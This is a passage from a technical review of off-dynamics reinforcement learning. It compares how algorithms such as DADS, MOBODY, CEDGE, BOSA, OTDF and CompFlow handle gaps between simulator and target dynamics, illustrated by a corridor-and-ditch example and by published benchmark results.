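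Prior knowledge about the shift changes the result. Qu and colleagues call a shift β-separable if every state-action pair has either identical dynamics in the two domains or dynamics that differ by at least β in total variation. They also assume that some policy reaches each pair in the target with probability at least σ at some step. Their algorithm, HySRL, then works in two stages:

1. It explores the target, ignoring rewards, until it has estimated every pair's transition probabilities to within β/4. It marks a pair as shifted if the source and target estimates differ by more than β/2.
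2. It learns a policy using target data for the shifted pairs and source data for the rest, and concentrates its exploration on the shifted pairs.

Let B be the set of shifted pairs and |B| their number. The target samples needed are then of order

H³|B|/ε² + H²S²A/(σβ)²

The second term is the number of samples needed to find the shifted pairs, and it does not grow as the required accuracy becomes stricter. If σβ is too small for this search to reduce the total number of samples, HySRL uses only target data. With 1,000 states and ten actions, a shift confined to 100 of the 10,000 pairs makes the first term a hundredth of the number of samples needed to learn from the target alone.

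When the source lacks some states, the learner needs more target data. The theorem requires plenty of source data for every state-action pair, and Qu and colleagues handle gaps by adding the poorly covered pairs to B. In the corridor, the two pairs on the short route are shifted and the two in the ditch have no source data, so the learner must study four of the six pairs in the target. With several simulators, it would have to study only the pairs that all of them get wrong.

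Separability also helps little in deterministic systems. The sliding block satisfies it perfectly, with β = 1, because every push that moves the block ends in a different place in the simulator than in the target. But B then includes all those pushes, so the source data are almost no help, even though each simulated stopping point is only slightly wrong.

Qu and colleagues tested HySRL on a grid of 16 cells, three of which they turned into traps that the agent could not leave in the target. HySRL learned the best policy with about a million target samples, faster than a leading algorithm that used only target data. It still did better than that algorithm when they set β too high. However, their source dataset covered every cell and action, so the experiment tested changed transitions rather than missing states.

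### What the theorems leave open

Lu and colleagues' lower bound shows that no algorithm can guarantee finding a nearly optimal robust policy for every problem by interacting with the source alone. A particular agent may still choose the right action in the ditch, either by luck or by generalizing from other states. The proofs treat each state as unrelated to the others, but a neural network that has learned to climb out of other ditches might climb out of this one too. Whether it does depends on how it extrapolates, which these theorems do not address.

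None of the theorems implies that the missing part is hard to learn in the target. An agent on the short route has a 95% chance of slipping at least once within 59 target steps, and trying each action in the ditch then shows which one leads out. A few dozen target steps can therefore provide information that a million source steps cannot. Qu and colleagues' lower bound is consistent with this, because it limits only how much source data can reduce the need for target data in the worst case.

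However, the target data must include the ditch. A fixed dataset recorded on the long route does not, and no theorem here removes that requirement. An agent that collects its own target data can gather data there, but only by risking falling in before it knows how to get out.

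## Reweighting, mixing and generating source transitions

DARC trains the policy only on source transitions, with corrected rewards. Later algorithms also change the training data. Some blend source transitions with target ones, and others learn from both domains to generate transitions that neither dataset contains.

In 2024, Le Pham Van and colleagues proposed a blending algorithm called DADS (dynamics adaptation with deficient support). It selects source transitions that resemble the target's, a step they call skewing, then averages them with real target transitions.

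### Skewing the source towards the target

Skewing starts from an optimization problem. For each state and action, DADS looks for next-state probabilities P that are close to the target's without straying too far from the source's:

minimize KL(P ‖ P_tar) subject to KL(P ‖ P_src) ≤ ε

A Lagrange multiplier μ turns the limit into a penalty, so the quantity to minimize becomes KL(P ‖ P_tar) + μ KL(P ‖ P_src). Setting its derivative to zero, with the probabilities required to add up to one, gives

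(1 + μ) log P = log P_tar + μ log P_src + constant

and therefore

P*(s'|s,a) ∝ P_src(s'|s,a)^(μ/(1+μ)) × P_tar(s'|s,a)^(1/(1+μ))

A larger μ keeps P* closer to the source. At μ = 1, P* is the square root of the product of the two probabilities, rescaled to sum to one.

A product is zero if either factor is zero, so for any positive μ, P* gives no probability to an outcome that the source cannot produce. The constraint already implies this, because KL(P ‖ P_src) is infinite for any P that includes such an outcome. At μ = 0 the constraint disappears and P* equals the target's dynamics, slips included. But DADS does not sample from P* directly. It draws from stored source transitions, with probabilities proportional to

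w(s,a,s') = (P_tar(s'|s,a) / P_src(s'|s,a))^(1/(1+μ))

and no weight can select a slip that was never stored. DADS estimates the ratio with two classifiers, as DARC does.

The table shows how often, after skewing, a step on the short route ends in the ditch. The middle column is for a simulator that produces one slip in 10,000 steps, and the last column is for the original corridor.

| μ | Source slips once in 10,000 steps | Source never slips |
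|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0.43% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.035% | 0 |

Skewing therefore helps when the source produces an important transition too rarely. At μ = 1, it makes the rare slip 23 times as common. In the original corridor, however, every transition from the short route gets a weight of √0.95, or about 0.975, and still ends on the route.

For the sliding block without noise, every push that moves the block has a true weight of zero. Skewing therefore cannot select any of these pushes unless noise in the classifiers' inputs keeps their estimated weights above zero, as it does in DARC.

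### Averaging whole transitions

To reach outcomes that the source lacks, DADS uses MixUp, a technique from supervised learning that trains a model on weighted averages of pairs of examples. It pairs each skewed source transition with a randomly chosen target transition and averages every component:

(s, a, r, s')_mix = λ (s, a, r, s')_src + (1 − λ) (s, a, r, s')_tar

Ideally, the two transitions would share the same state and action and differ only in their next states. Le Pham Van and colleagues point out that such pairs rarely occur when states and actions are continuous, and that even the nearest neighbours can be far apart. They therefore average all four components. Because an episode cannot be partly over, DADS uses the target transition unchanged if either transition ends the episode.

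The coefficient λ is drawn from a Beta(0.2, 0.2) distribution, so about a third of its values are below 0.1, a third are above 0.9, and the rest are in between. Many mixed transitions are therefore close copies of target transitions and can supply a missing slip almost unchanged.

Averaging makes sense for the sliding block. If a push moves the block 100 centimetres in the source and 98 in the target, an equal mixture gives 99, the distance it would slide on a table of intermediate roughness. Averaging two transitions from the same domain also gives a valid transition if the next state is a linear function of the state and action.

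This fails at a wall. Suppose a ball rolls without friction towards a wall at 2 metres that exists only in the target. It starts a 0.2-second step at 1.9 metres, moving at 1 metre per second, and the agent applies no force. In the target, the ball reaches the wall halfway through the step and bounces back to 1.9 metres. In the source, it rolls on to 2.1 metres. Mixing these two transitions has the following results.

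| λ | Position after the step | Velocity after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (target) | 1.90 m | −1.0 m/s |
| 0.1 | 1.92 m | −0.8 m/s |
| 0.5 | 2.00 m | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.08 m | 0.8 m/s |
| 1 (source) | 2.10 m | 1.0 m/s |

None of the three mixtures can happen in either domain. At λ = 0.5 the ball stops against the wall, and at λ = 0.9 it passes through the wall and loses speed.

Le Pham Van and colleagues acknowledge that mixing a target transition with an arbitrary source transition can produce a transition that would never occur in the target, and that this could at times hurt performance. They therefore skew the source transitions first so that those unlikely in the target are rarely mixed. With exact weights, skewing would remove the transition in which the ball rolls through the wall, because its probability in the target is zero.

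However, skewing does not remove source transitions that are valid in both domains, and mixing these can also produce impossible transitions. Suppose the source transition is a ball rolling freely from 0.9 to 1.1 metres. Averaging it equally with the bounce gives a ball that starts at 1.4 metres, moving at 1 metre per second, and comes to rest at 1.5 metres with nothing in its way. A walking robot makes and breaks contact with the ground at every stride, so such mixtures could be common in the tasks people use these algorithms for.

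### The second correction and the training loop

The skewed and mixed transitions together form what the paper calls the modified source. Its transition probabilities still differ from the target's, so DADS corrects the rewards as DARC does, but with the modified source in place of the original:

Δr = log P_tar(s'|s,a) − log P_msrc(s'|s,a)

Estimating this requires a second pair of classifiers, which learn to separate target transitions from modified ones. (The printed pseudocode trains them on the original source data, but the text makes clear that this is a misprint.) One iteration then runs as follows:

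1. The agent acts in the source and, on every tenth iteration, in the target. DADS stores both sets of transitions.
2. DADS draws a batch of source transitions using the skewing weights and an equal number of target transitions uniformly at random.
3. It mixes the two batches pair by pair.
4. It adds Δr to the rewards of the skewed transitions and the mixed ones.
5. It updates both pairs of classifiers and trains the policy on the corrected transitions with soft actor-critic.

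Suppose mixing puts slips into 1% of the modified steps on the short route. Each slip then gets a bonus of log(0.05/0.01), or 1.6, because slips are still rarer than in the target. Each ordinary step gets a penalty of log(0.99/0.95), or 0.041. The average is a penalty of about 0.025 per step, half of DARC's 0.051. The policy can now also learn what happens in the ditch.

The second correction also partly protects against impossible mixtures. A ball that stops in open space never appears in the target data, so its true Δr is minus infinity, and a good classifier would penalize it heavily. But a classifier trained on few target transitions might penalize a realistic mixture just as heavily if it is unlike those transitions.

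### What happens without each step

Le Pham Van and colleagues removed the steps one at a time and retrained the policy. They report learning curves over five random seeds, with those for the walker in the main text and those for the other robots in an appendix. In these tests, the source and target added random noise to the next state, drawn from distributions that only partly overlapped.

Removing skewing noticeably lowered returns in the target in most tasks and made them unstable. Removing MixUp also lowered returns, most of all when the source and target overlapped least. This is expected if skewing cannot fill a gap in the source's support.

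The second result could also be due to the loss of target data, however. DADS trains its policy on target transitions only through the mixed batch, so removing MixUp also removes all target experience from policy training. The paper does not test a version that adds unmixed target transitions to the skewed ones, which would show whether averaging itself helps. The tests may also favour averaging, because adding noise with a different mean shifts the next state slightly, much as the change in friction does for the sliding block.

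They also tried six values of μ: 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2 and 4. Values between 2/3 and 1 worked best, and they used 1 in all their main experiments. Performance dropped sharply at μ = 0. They attribute this to DADS selecting only source transitions that closely resemble the target's, which leaves too little variety for mixing. Extreme weights may also contribute. If the source slips once in 10,000 steps, a slip has a weight of 500 at μ = 0 but only 22 at μ = 1.

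### Averages stay between their endpoints

DADS needs target samples from the region that the source does not cover. An average lies between the points being averaged. If the long route is at 0 metres, the short route at 1 metre and the ditch at 1.3 metres, no mixture of steps on the two routes can reach the ditch.

If the ditch lay between the routes, at 0.5 metres, mixing could produce transitions there, but they would be wrong. An equal mixture of a step on the long route and a step on the short one starts and ends at 0.5 metres, with a reward of 0.95. If treated as real, this transition would give the ditch a value of 95, although an agent that walks there earns nothing.

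In the experiments, DADS gathered target data throughout training, about 100,000 steps in a run of a million. On the short route, that would be enough to record thousands of slips. The data would probably include successful climbs too, because soft actor-critic keeps its choices partly random. An agent that settled on the long route would record no slips or climbs.

### Learning the target's dynamics from both domains

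MOBODY (2025) generates new transitions with a neural network that models the target, instead of averaging recorded ones. It works with fixed datasets of a million source transitions and 5,000 target transitions. Guo and colleagues argue that 5,000 transitions are too few to learn the target's dynamics from scratch, and that a network trained on the pooled data would mostly reproduce the source.

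Their solution rests on the observation that reaching the same next state can require different actions in the two domains. To slide a block 100 centimetres on the rougher real table, for example, an agent has to push slightly harder than in the simulator. The predicted next state is

ŝ' = φ_T(φ_E(s) + ψ(φ_E(s), a))

where φ_E encodes the state, ψ encodes the action and φ_T turns their sum into a next state. Both domains share φ_E and φ_T, but each has its own ψ. If the target's ψ learns to treat a real push like the slightly weaker simulated push that has the same effect, φ_T can apply what it learned from the source.

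MOBODY trains the network to meet three goals:

- **Predicting the next state:** the squared error between ŝ' and the recorded next state should be small in both domains.
- **Matching encodings:** the encoded state and action should add up to the encoding of the next state, which pushes the differences between the domains into ψ.
- **Recovering the state:** when ψ is set to zero, as if the agent took no action, φ_T should return the original state. This stops the encodings from collapsing to a single value.

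MOBODY then generates rollouts from recorded states in either dataset. The current policy chooses the actions, and the dynamics network predicts the next states. A separate network, also trained on both datasets, predicts the rewards. MOBODY trains seven copies of the dynamics network and lowers the predicted reward where they disagree. The policy trains on the rollouts, the target data, and the source data with DARA's reward correction. An extra term keeps the policy's actions close to recorded ones, with more weight where the estimated value in the target is high.

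This design suits missing transitions better than missing states. The simulated block never stops at 98 centimetres after a full push, but it does after a weaker one, so the source data are still useful. No action in the source corridor leads to the ditch, so the network would have to learn about the ditch from the target data alone.

Random slips cause a further problem, because a network that minimizes squared error predicts the average outcome. On the short route that is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.3 = 1.015 metres, so in the rollouts the agent would drift 1.5 centimetres towards the ditch and never fall in. With enough data, all seven copies would predict this figure, so the penalty for disagreement would not reveal the error. The tests of MOBODY would not expose the problem either, because they use deterministic robot simulations.

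### How accurate are MOBODY's predictions?

Guo and colleagues scored policies on a scale where a random policy in the target gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Over 32 tasks with altered gravity or friction, MOBODY's scores add up to 1,427, compared with 986 for the best baseline. Over 32 tasks with altered joints or body shapes, the totals are 1,515 and 1,206.

The largest gains came under severe shifts. On the walker at five times normal gravity, MOBODY scored 46 and no other method exceeded 6, although MOBODY's score varied widely between three runs. When Guo and colleagues replaced MOBODY's dynamics network with one trained only on target data, the score fell to 3.6. In another comparison, adding rollouts improved the results of two versions of the policy training, while changing the policy training without rollouts made little difference. The improvement therefore appears to come from the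 rollouts.

Higher scores are only indirect evidence that the generated transitions are correct. Guo and colleagues also measured prediction error directly by comparing predicted rollouts with real ones under MOBODY's policy. This test covered four tasks, all at half the normal gravity or friction.

| Task | Error, trained on target data only | Error, trained on pooled data | Error, MOBODY |
|---|---|---|---|
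| Walker, half friction | 2.23 | 1.96 | 1.25 |
| Walker, half gravity | 2.11 | 1.87 | 1.93 |
| Ant, half friction | 2.99 | 2.01 | 1.88 |
| Ant, half gravity | 1.57 | 1.53 | 1.46 |

MOBODY had the lowest error on three of the four tasks, but its advantage over the network trained on pooled data was large only for the walker at half friction. The comparison leaves out the severe shifts, where MOBODY gained most. The published errors are averaged over all states in the test rollouts, so they don't show how accurate the predictions are for any states that lie outside both datasets.

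### Guiding a diffusion model towards the target

When a model predicts one step at a time, each error affects the next prediction. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) introduces CEDGE, an algorithm that is meant to avoid this by generating several steps at once. CEDGE uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from data and can then turn pure noise into new samples.

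CEDGE trains the diffusion model only on source trajectories, in segments of 4 steps for the half cheetah and the ant and 32 for the walker and the hopper. Left alone, the model would generate more source-like trajectories. CEDGE steers it with an energy function E, chosen so that

p*(τ) ∝ q_src(τ) × exp(−E(τ))

Here q_src is the distribution of source trajectories, and p* is a desired distribution like DARC's, which favours high-reward trajectories that fit the target's dynamics. Taking logarithms and cancelling the shared starting distribution gives, up to a constant,

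E(τ) = Σ [log P_src(s'|s,a) − log P_tar(s'|s,a)] − Σ γ^t r(s,a) + Σ log π_β(a|s)

where π_β is the policy that recorded the source data. The first sum, the domain energy, is minus DARC's reward correction, and CEDGE estimates it with the same kind of classifiers. The second favours high returns, and the third offsets the recording policy's preference for certain actions. In practice, CEDGE gives each sum its own weight.

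Generation starts from random noise and repeats these steps 20 times:

1. The diffusion model estimates the clean trajectory hidden in the noise.
2. CEDGE calculates how small changes to the noisy trajectory would alter its energy.
3. It moves the trajectory towards both the clean estimate and lower energy, then adds a little fresh noise, except at the end.

CEDGE discards generated trajectories with high domain energy, then those with low predicted returns. It trains a policy on the remaining trajectories and the 5,000 target transitions using implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm. Another version skips this training and plans with the diffusion model, generating 64 possible futures at each step and taking the first action of the most promising one.

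The formula for p* has the same limitation as skewing, because it reweights source trajectories. A trajectory with a slip has zero probability under q_src, and no finite energy can make that probability positive. The actual generator is less restricted, since random noise and guidance can push a trajectory outside the source data. But outside that data, only the learned guidance steers the trajectory towards the target's dynamics. If the target data contain no slips, the classifiers can't learn from them where the ditch is or what "climb" does there.

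*DADiff* (2026), published two months later, also applies diffusion models to off-dynamics learning, but uses them to measure how much the domains differ and adapts the policy accordingly.

### How much the generated data add

On the 32 gravity and friction tasks, policies trained with CEDGE scored 1,504 in total, 5% more than MOBODY. On the 32 tasks with altered joints or bodies, they scored 1,551, 2% more. The planner did much worse on gravity and friction, with a total of 909. CEDGE can reuse its diffusion model for each new target, which cut the time to train a policy for one walker task from about 9.1 hours to 4.8, compared with 7.8 for MOBODY.

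The CEDGE paper also compares training data for the half cheetah and the walker while keeping IQL as the learning algorithm. The following totals sum its published scores over these 16 tasks, alongside MOBODY's total for the same tasks.

| Training data or method | Total score |
|---|---|
| Source data only | 410 |
| Source and target data | 548 |
| Target data only | 735 |
| Target data and unguided diffusion samples | 296 |
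| Target data and CEDGE samples | 827 |
| MOBODY | 828 |

Leaving out the source data raises IQL's total from 548 to 735, two-thirds of the difference between training on both datasets and using CEDGE. CEDGE and MOBODY each score about an eighth higher than IQL trained on the 5,000 target transitions alone. Those transitions came from a reasonably competent policy trained in the target, which probably helps explain why so few of them give such a good result.

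Generated data can also fail where the original simulator's data would have helped. On the half cheetah at half gravity, IQL scored 45 with source data alone but 2.5 with CEDGE's samples and the target data. Filtering the source data in the same way usually gave lower scores than CEDGE, so filtering does not explain most of CEDGE's overall benefit.

Unguided samples made the policy much worse, so guidance clearly matters. But the paper's experiments measure only returns and running times, which don't show whether an individual generated transition obeys the target's dynamics. CEDGE's domain energy cannot verify this, because it both guides the generation and filters the results. If the classifiers wrongly score an impossible transition well during generation, they are likely to do so again during filtering.

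The generated transitions would be easy to check directly on these benchmarks because the target is also a simulator. Researchers could place the simulated robot in a generated state, apply the generated action and compare the outcome with the generated next state. Reporting the errors separately for states far from both datasets would show how well the method extrapolates. On a physical robot, the same check would require putting the robot in those states, which may be the danger engineers used a simulator to avoid.

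## Filtering data, constraining the policy and exploring the target

Mixing and generating transitions both try to fill the gap in the simulator. Engineers can instead train the agent to stay where the simulator is right, or send it into the target to learn what happens where the simulator is wrong. In the corridor, an agent that refuses every action with unsupported mass takes the long route and earns 90. That is more than the 16.8 earned by an agent that falls and keeps walking, but less than the 95.3 earned by one that climbs out. An agent that explores can reach 95.3, but it has to fall into the ditch before it can learn to get out.

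Avoidance sacrifices more reward when the safe alternative is poor. If the long route gave a reward of 0.5 per step, the cautious agent would get a return of 50 and forgo 45.3. A strict avoidance rule would also forbid every push of the sliding block. Published methods therefore use softer rules, which favour source data that resemble the target's and keep the policy close to recorded actions.

### Support constraints on values and actions

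BOSA, the algorithm that Liu and colleagues proposed, learns from a large source dataset and a small target dataset. It starts by fitting two models. A transition model, trained only on target data, estimates how likely each next state is in the target. An action model, trained on both datasets, estimates how likely each action is in the combined data. BOSA then constrains both parts of the learning:

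- **Values:** BOSA ignores any transition whose estimated target likelihood falls below a threshold. It trains five copies of the transition model and uses the lowest estimate. It also pushes down the values of source state-action pairs, so that the policy is less likely to exploit an overestimate.
- **Policy:** BOSA looks for actions with high estimated values, but requires their average log-likelihood under the action model to stay above another threshold.

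Liu and colleagues used standard simulated robots as the target and the same robots with altered body mass or noisy joints as the source. They kept 10% of the usual target data, about 100,000 transitions where the full dataset has a million. Over 18 tasks, BOSA scored on average 25.6% below the best result that competing methods achieved with all the target data. Four other offline algorithms, trained on the same mixture as BOSA, scored 50% to 93% below that result. BOSA beat DARA's reward correction by a smaller margin. On the six altered-mass tasks that both methods attempted, BOSA's scores totaled 415 and DARA's best scores totaled 383. With noisy joints, the totals were 418 and 413.

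Removing the filter on transitions lowered BOSA's performance by around 20%, but removing the constraint on the policy lowered it much more. Liu and colleagues concluded that unfamiliar actions, more than unfamiliar dynamics, were still the main problem in these tasks.

The filter mattered more when the extra data were bad. In another test, the source data came from a deliberately imperfect model of the target. On one hopper task, adding these data reduced the score of SPOT, an algorithm with a similar policy constraint but no filter, from 62.5 to 0.7. BOSA scored 66.6.

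### Ranking source data by transport cost

In *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation with Optimal Transport and Dataset Constraint*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2025) worked with only about 5,000 target transitions. They argue that neural networks overfit on so few examples, which makes learned classifiers and transition models unreliable. Their algorithm, OTDF (optimal transport data filtering), ranks the source data without training a network.

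OTDF joins the state, action and next state of each transition into a single vector. It then matches the whole source dataset to the whole target dataset so that the total distance between matched vectors is as small as possible. Source transitions that are farthest from their matches rank lowest. With a million source transitions, this takes less than five minutes on a graphics processor, and it is needed only once per pair of datasets.

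Each OTDF training batch is half source data and half target data. OTDF discards the lowest-ranked 20% of the source half and gives the rest weights between 0.37 and 1 when it learns values. It also rewards the policy for choosing actions that are likely under a model of the target dataset's actions alone. BOSA models the actions in both datasets, so the more plentiful source data can dominate its model.

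Lyu and colleagues tested four robots with three grades of source data and three of target data, which makes 36 tasks for each type of shift. All methods in the table used both datasets.

| Total score over 36 tasks | IQL, no adaptation | DARA | BOSA | OTDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered body shape | 798 | 817 | 646 | 1,274 |
| Altered gravity | 825 | 851 | 763 | 1,161 |

BOSA scored below plain IQL on both shifts, probably because its transition model had so little target data. OTDF's advantage was also uneven. Summed over the nine half-cheetah tasks with altered gravity, OTDF scored 251, while IQL scored 301.

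The main comparison leaves out IQL trained on target data alone, which outperformed IQL trained on the mixed data in the tests of CEDGE. Lyu and colleagues did vary the share of source data on four tasks, and found that neither rejecting all nor keeping all of it was ideal. Turning off the policy constraint gave unsatisfactory results.

Kong and colleagues point out that a high transport cost doesn't necessarily mean that the dynamics differ. Suppose a simulator reproduces the corridor perfectly, but the source data cover both routes and the target data only the long one. OTDF has to match the short-route steps to steps a metre away on the long route, so it ranks the short-route steps lowest even though they are accurate. OTDF also keeps 80% of each source batch and discards the rest, regardless of how accurate the simulator is.

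### Clusters, values, representations and trajectories

A simulator may be accurate in some regions and poor in others. Xia, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this with an algorithm called LoDADA. It works as follows:

1. It groups the target transitions into clusters with similar next states, usually 30 or 50 of them for the robots.
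2. It assigns each source transition to the nearest cluster and discards those that are too far away.
3. In each cluster, it trains a classifier to tell source state-action pairs from target ones, and uses the output to estimate the KL divergence of the source relative to the target.
4. It keeps 90% of the source data in clusters with low divergence, 80% where the divergence is moderate and 70% where it is high.

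LoDADA then trains IQL on the remaining source data, which it weights, and adds a policy constraint like OTDF's. On 32 tasks with altered gravity or friction, again with 5,000 target transitions, it scored 1,207 in total, compared with 1,007 for OTDF, 895 for IQL and 826 for BOSA. In another test, Xia and colleagues added different amounts of noise to different regions of the source data, and LoDADA beat OTDF by 29%. Its results were fairly stable with half the target data but declined more noticeably with 500 to 1,000 transitions. Xia and colleagues warn that LoDADA may also do worse when the source and target barely overlap.

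Selection has limits when the shift is severe. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, no method scored above 9 on the walker at five times normal gravity. They did not include MOBODY, which generates transitions and has a reported score of 46 for the same kind of shift.

According to Kong and colleagues, value-guided data filtering (VGDF, 2023) keeps source transitions whose estimated values are consistent with the target's. This suits the corridor in principle, because a slip matters a great deal to an agent that walks and very little to one that climbs. However, the agent first needs a reliable estimate of the ditch's value.

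PAR (2024) lowers the reward of source transitions whose learned representations differ from the target's. Xia and colleagues relate this mismatch to the KL divergence between the source and target dynamics. That divergence is infinite in the corridor when it is measured for the target relative to the source, as in PAR.

Daoudi and colleagues adapted trust-region methods, which limit how far each update can move a policy. Their algorithm, FOOD, keeps training in the simulator but adds a reward for imitating five recorded target trajectories. The version that compares whole transitions had a median score of 0.36, compared with 0.04 for DARC, on the scale where training in the target scores 1.

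### Why filtering does not remove the ditch

Filters remove source transitions that do not fit the target, but the corridor simulator produces none. An ordinary step on the short route has a probability of 0.95 in the target, so it would pass any reasonable BOSA threshold. If the target data include the short route, OTDF can match the simulated steps to identical real ones, and LoDADA's classifiers can barely tell the two apart. The problem is that the source data lack slips, and discarding other transitions cannot supply them. Filtering is better suited to the opposite error, such as a simulator that lets the agent pass through a real wall.

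These methods can still keep an agent off the short route, but mainly because of where the target data were collected. If the data cover only the long route, BOSA's transition model has to extrapolate to the short one. If it assigns a low likelihood to the simulated steps there, BOSA would remove them and also lower their values. OTDF's policy constraint favours the long route because no target recording shows an agent choosing the short one. An agent trained with either method would probably earn 90.

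If the recorded agent instead took the short route, slipped and climbed out, both methods could learn to do the same and earn 95.3. But if it always walked in the ditch, the policy constraint would discourage climbing, the only action that helps. FOOD's designers removed the poor target trajectories, which causes a related problem if only walks without slips remain.

### From source outcomes to target outcomes

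Kong and colleagues developed CompFlow for agents that can still act in the target. It estimates where the source and target dynamics differ, reuses source data where the difference is small, and is meant to encourage exploration where it is large.

CompFlow uses flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into realistic samples. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) describe the usual procedure in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*. Each training example pairs a noise sample x₀ with a data sample x₁, and the network learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ at a point on the straight line between them. To generate a new sample, one starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocities for one unit of time.

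CompFlow joins two flows end to end:

1. The source flow turns noise into a next state for a given state and action. It trains on the plentiful source data.
2. The target flow starts from the source flow's output and moves it to where the next state would be in the target. It trains on the few target transitions collected so far.

For the sliding block, the source flow would produce a stopping point near 100 centimetres, and the target flow would only have to learn to move it back two centimetres. In Kong and colleagues' tests, this arrangement predicted target transitions more accurately than a single flow trained from noise. They also derive a tighter error bound for it whenever the source's outcomes are closer to the target's than random noise is.

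The distance the target flow moves its inputs also measures the dynamics gap. To minimize this distance, CompFlow uses optimal transport to pair simulated and real next states during training. Real states and actions rarely repeat exactly, so the pairing also penalizes differences between the states and actions. CompFlow also runs the source flow on state-action pairs from the target data, so both sides of the match cover the same situations. This avoids the problem OTDF has when its datasets cover different routes.

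The gap is the square root of the average squared distance moved. Kong and colleagues prove that it equals the Wasserstein distance W2 when data is unlimited and the penalty is large enough. Squaring gives long moves more weight than they have in W1, the distance used earlier. If 5% of steps on the short route end in a ditch 30 centimetres away, W1 is 1.5 centimetres and W2 is √(0.05 × 30²) = 6.7 centimetres.

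The proof assumes that the source's outcomes are spread out, which rules out deterministic simulators. A flow sends each starting point to a single destination, so if the corridor simulator always returns the same point, the target flow must either leave every agent on the route or put every agent in the ditch. In practice, the source flow's outputs would vary slightly, and the target flow would have to turn that variation into a 5% chance of falling. The sliding block doesn't have this problem because all its outcomes shift together.

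### A finite distance and a large loss

Transport cost stays finite on disjoint supports if the outcomes are a finite distance apart, because it multiplies probabilities by distances and never divides one probability by another. For the noiseless block, it is two centimetres.

But distance says little about consequences. The ditch could be right beside the path, with the same 5% chance of slipping.

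| Error in the simulator | W2 | Loss of return in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Ditch 30 cm from the path | 6.7 cm | 83.2 if the agent walks in it, 4.7 if it climbs |
| Ditch 1 cm from the path | 0.22 cm | 83.2 if the agent walks in it, 4.7 if it climbs |
| Block stops 2 cm short | 2 cm | At most 1.98 in the earlier example |

A method that ranked these errors by distance would treat the block as a more serious problem than the nearby ditch. It would discard harmless pushes before it discarded steps on the short route, and it would explore the wrong task. Changing the units or giving some directions more weight can help, but only if the engineer already knows which errors matter.

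Kong and colleagues deal with this in their performance theorem by assuming that rewards and dynamics change smoothly from state to state. As with the earlier smoothness bound, the constant in the theorem grows as the ditch gets closer to the path. Their proof also subtracts one upper bound on the loss from another, so it shows that replacing high-gap source data with target data improves the guarantee, but not that it must improve the policy.

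### Exploring where the gap is large

The main text of the CompFlow paper describes an agent that chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + β × gap(s,a)

where Q is the estimated return and β sets how much the agent favours places where the domains differ. In the corridor, the bonus would make the short route more attractive once the target data showed that agents slip there. Before the first recorded slip, the target flow has no evidence of a gap. Kong and colleagues list this kind of uncertainty among the limitations, since CompFlow does not account for errors in its own estimate.

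The printed algorithm differs from this description. The agent follows its ordinary policy, and CompFlow adds the bonus only to source transitions that pass the filter, which are those with the smallest gaps. Suppose a source batch is split evenly between the two routes and CompFlow keeps 50% of it. Only steps on the long route remain, and their gap is zero, so nothing encourages the agent to try the short route.

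Even so, the bonus seemed to help. In all five tests that compared values of β, setting β to zero gave the worst or second-worst result. Larger bonuses worked best when friction had changed, and moderate ones usually worked best when the robot's shape had changed.

The main experiments covered 27 tasks, with three robots, three types of shift and three source datasets. Each agent took 40,000 steps in the target.

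| Method | Source data used | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| SAC (soft actor-critic) | None | 878 |
| SAC with an imitation term | All | 1,920 |
| H2O | All, weighted | 1,783 |
| VGDF with an imitation term | Filtered by value | 1,868 |
| PAR with an imitation term | All, with penalties | 1,803 |
| CompFlow | Lowest-gap share | 2,193 |

Simply using all the source data did better than three methods designed to correct it. CompFlow had the highest return on 19 tasks. However, these are raw returns, which are much larger for the half cheetah than for the other robots, so the half cheetah accounts for about 85% of CompFlow's advantage over SAC with imitation. CompFlow also beat the next-best method by 8.8% in a simulation of ranger patrols, where it used data from one Ugandan national park to plan patrols in another.

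### What a fall costs

Kong and colleagues report returns after the 40,000 steps, but not the reward the agents lost during those steps. That loss hardly matters in a simulator, but on a physical robot each fall takes time and can break something.

In the corridor, an agent that chooses at random in the ditch gets out in two steps on average, and it learns what "climb" does from a single success. But if it walks for 100 steps before trying to climb, it misses the reward of 90 it would have earned in that time on the long route. Once it knows how to climb, it averages 0.952 per step on the short route, only 0.052 more than on the long one, so it needs about 1,700 further steps to make up the loss.

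The agent also continues to fall after it has learned to climb. If each fall causes damage worth c, the value of the short route drops from 95.3 to about 95.3 − 4.7c. Once c exceeds 1.1, roughly the reward for a single step, the long route is better even for an expert climber. Engineers who expect falls to be this damaging therefore have a good reason to avoid the short route, whatever the agent could learn there.

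| Response | Target data | Likely route | Return in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse unsupported mass | Enough to reveal the slips | Long | 90 |
| Filter and constrain the policy | Long route only | Long | 90 |
| Filter and constrain the policy | Short route, with slips and climbs | Short | 95.3 |
| Filter and constrain the policy | Short route, with falls removed | Short | 16.8 to 95.3 |
| Explore | Collected while learning | Short | 95.3 after learning, less any damage from falls |

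### Scores that cannot be compared

The published results do not settle which response works best, because the experiments differ in almost every respect.

| Method | Access to the target | Tasks | Score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOSA | 10% of a standard dataset | 18, altered mass or noisy joints | Shortfall from the best result with all target data |
| OTDF | About 5,000 recorded transitions | 36 for each type of shift | Total normalized score |
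| LoDADA | 5,000 recorded transitions | 32, altered gravity or friction | Total normalized score |
| FOOD | Five trajectories, 500 or 1,000 steps in total | 8, mixed | Median between source-only and target training |
| CompFlow | 40,000 steps chosen by the agent | 27, altered shape, joints or friction | Average raw return |

CompFlow's agents had eight times as much target data as OTDF's and could choose where to collect it. LoDADA used datasets from ODRL, a shared benchmark for off-dynamics learning, while OTDF used datasets recorded for its own study. BOSA's ranking depends heavily on how much target data it has. It beat DARA's best total with 10% of the usual target data, but came last in both of OTDF's comparisons with 5,000 transitions.

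## Which benchmark designs expose missing support

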